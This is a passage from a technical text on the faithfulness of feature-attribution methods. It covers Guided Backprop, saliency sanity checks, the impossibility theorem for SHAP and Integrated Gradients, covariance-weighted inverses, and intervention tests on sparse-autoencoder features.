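Researchers first used such controls on backpropagation. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, studied Guided Backprop, which produces much sharper pictures than the gradient. At each ReLU unit that is on, it passes the signal back only if the signal is positive. In a small convolutional network with random weights and many filters, they proved, the result is approximately the input image, whichever class one asks about. The reasoning is roughly as follows:

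1. A filter switches on for an image patch if its product with the patch is positive. Random filters that do so point in many directions, but their average points along the patch.
2. The gradient multiplies each of these filters by a random weight from the layer above. The weights average to zero, so the filters cancel and only noise remains.
3. Guided Backprop drops the negative weights. The filters then add up instead of cancelling, and each patch reappears in the picture.

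The recovery is only partial in a trained network, because its filters discard some patches. Nie and colleagues made a tiny change to a photograph of a panda that caused VGG-16 to label it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, while the Guided Backprop picture stayed almost the same. Guided Backprop would score well on a stability test for this, although the network had changed its decision.

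Depth can also erase the difference between classes. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) proves that long products of matrices approach rank one under certain conditions. The proof excludes some special cases, such as matrices with orthogonal columns. The result matters most for rules that keep only positive contributions. For example, if five layers each multiply the signal by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the signals (1, 0) and (0, 1), which could stand for two different classes, come out as (122, 121) and (121, 122), and the two heatmaps would be practically identical.

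In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two general tests on the idea of changing the model. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

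The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, Guided Backprop failed, and Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were in between. With several blocks of an image network randomised, the last two still showed the bird in the photograph, and their ranking of pixels by absolute value remained similar. But the signs were scrambled, and the rank correlation of the signed values fell to about zero. Adebayo and colleagues explain that multiplying an image by random numbers leaves much of the image visible, especially for a digit on a background of zeros.

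Input minus baseline fails the weight test, and so does its variant with the extra factor if one compares the rankings by absolute value. An exact inverse of all the outputs would also fail, even if it were recomputed for the random network. Shu reports that maps fitted to one set of weights stop working with another, but this is a weaker control than a proper randomisation test, which would refit the maps first.

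Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out a weakness of the tests in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If a photograph contains only one object, attributions for a trained and a random network may both reasonably highlight it. They built a task from pairs of pictures, such as an espresso beside a baboon, in which only one picture determined the label. Guided Backprop passed on this task because it highlighted both pictures for the random network but only the relevant one for the trained network.

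This does not contradict the theorem about random networks, because training can make the filters discard the irrelevant picture, and partial recovery of the image then looks like a good explanation. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that passing the test may be too weak a condition to separate existing methods. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, randomises its own network layer by layer and reports both rank and ordinary correlations.

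### The impossibility theorem

The most general negative result concerns methods that most people would not suspect of ignoring the model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

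Suppose a user wants to know whether the prediction rises or falls as one feature increases within a distance δ of its current value, and sees only the attribution. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The baseline, or some of the baseline data, lies outside this neighbourhood.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to continue any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

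Let the specificity of a decision rule be its probability of recognising a rising model, and its sensitivity the probability of recognising a falling one, each for the worst model of that kind. Then every rule based on the attribution satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already reaches this limit, with ½ for both. The same holds for any other pair of local behaviours, such as "the feature matters here" and "it does not".

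The proof uses the fact that, for a model with one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal f(x) − f(x′). One can therefore keep the model's behaviour near x fixed and change it elsewhere to give the attribution any desired value. In this example, the input is 0, the baseline is 2, and the models are linear between the listed points.

| Model | f(0) | f(1) | f(2) | Slope at the input | Attribution |
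| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rises, then falls | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Falls, then rises | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Linearity extends the argument to models with more features, since one can add the other features as separate terms.

This is a worst case, and real networks might behave better, but the slope and the attribution can have opposite signs even in very simple models. Let f(x) = ax² − x, with the input at 1 and baseline data equally divided between −0.8 and 0.8. The slope at the input is 2a − 1, while the attribution is 0.36a − 1. For a = 1, the slope is 1 and the attribution is −0.64. If a comes from a standard normal distribution, the signs disagree about 31% of the time.

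Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one feature by up to 10% of its range and compared the model's response with the attribution. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The theorem and the experiments are strong reasons not to assume that a positive SHAP value means increasing the feature will increase the model's output. They do not show that SHAP fails to divide the difference between the model's output and the baseline among the features, which is the task its formula defines.

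The theorem doesn't cover inverse-based attributions, because a nonzero method cannot be both complete and equivariant. Whether they answer such local questions depends on the inverse:

- The pseudo-inverse has the same signs as the gradient. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient does settle whether a feature matters locally if the neighbourhood is small enough.
- The covariance-weighted inverse can give a wrong impression. In the example from neuroscience with weights proportional to (1, 2), its attribution was (1, 0), although increasing the second feature alone raises the output. The gradient is still recoverable from the attribution, as S⁻¹a/(aᵀS⁻¹a), if one knows S and can invert it.
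- An inverse for a finite output step may reveal the direction but not the slope. Suppose one model has a slope of 1 from 0 to 1, and another has a slope of ½ up to 0.5 and 1½ after that. Both need an input change of 1 to raise the output by 1, so both get the same attribution at 0.
- Input minus baseline contains no information about the model and is no better than guessing.

### Directions in which the data never vary

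When S has no inverse, the covariance-weighted attribution permanently loses information. A result about language models makes this loss precise. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's activations as combinations of a few features out of thousands, to find features whose activity correlates with some behaviour. They then edit those features to change the behaviour. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) ask whether the observed data determine the effect of such an edit.

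In general they do not. Let ζ be a vector perpendicular to every difference between two data points, let x₁ be one of the data points, and define

G(x) = F(x) + ζ·(x − x₁)

F and G have the same output on all the data, so every correlation or regression gives the same result for both. But their gradients differ by ζ, which can be arbitrarily large. If an edit has a component in a direction in which the data never vary, the data are compatible with any effect. Anyone who has the network's weights can resolve this ambiguity by computing the gradient.

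The covariance-weighted inverse reopens the gap even when the gradient is known. The directions in which the data vary are exactly the range of S, so Sζ = 0 and

S(g + ζ) = Sg

Suppose two pixels are equal in every photograph and have variance 1. Model F outputs the first pixel and model G outputs the second. Their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the covariance-weighted attribution is (1, 1) for both. If the correlation between the pixels is 0.99 instead, the attributions are still nearly the same, (1, 0.99) for F and (0.99, 1) for G.

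As with exact SHAP, this makes manipulation through unrealistic inputs harder, but it can also hide the network's dependence on a feature. If a corner pixel is black in every photograph in the data, its attribution is zero, even if the network has a large weight on that pixel and its output would change if the pixel were brighter. An engineer looking for a hidden trigger of this kind needs the gradient or an experiment.

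With real data the loss is large. The differences between 10,000 photographs span at most 9,999 dimensions, so a covariance matrix estimated from them suppresses at least 140,529 of the 150,528 dimensions. Many of these directions probably vary in the wider population, and a larger data set would restore some of them.

### Filters, combined with interventions

A defender of stability and equivariance can accept all of this and still use the requirements to expose defects, without treating a pass as evidence of faithfulness. When the pseudo-inverse fails the vector law after a switch from centimetres to millimetres, we can see that it relies on a hidden choice about how to measure length. When an attribution jumps between two nearly identical inputs, we can check whether the model has a kink there or the method drew different random samples. Adebayo and colleagues defend their own tests in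 the same way, arguing that one can reject a method for a task if it ignores something the task depends on. This seems the right way to use both requirements, although failing them isn't always a fault, as with stability in the recourse example and the vector law for gradients.

Positive evidence of faithfulness has to come from interventions, which change the input or the network's activations and measure the effect. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the language model Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that a statistical method ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Across four models, the gradient predicted the direction of such changes in 91% to 97% of cases where there was an effect, compared with only 17% to 35% for a regression on the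 observed activations. The covariance-weighted inverse of a linear model is also a set of regression slopes, so it needs testing by intervention more than the gradient does.

Inverse-based attributions are easy to check because they are proposed changes to the input. In the delivery model with cost and emissions as outputs, the change (1, −1) is supposed to add €1 and leave emissions the same, and it does. With different prices, the same change would fail this check.

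However, the test must not subtract the whole difference from the baseline, x − x′. Doing so always gives the baseline and the full change in the prediction, so input minus baseline would get a perfect score as an attribution. The two models that each use one of two identical pixels also pass a test that brightens both pixels together, so the test must change one pixel at a time to distinguish them.

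Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that using interventions to find out whether a model with a Lipschitz constant of 1 responds to a ten-pixel watermark can take roughly 20,000 evaluations, for a detection rate of just over 90%. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of pixels in the watermark. Testing an attribution for coordinate equivariance takes only two runs of the method, so it makes sense to do that before intervening.
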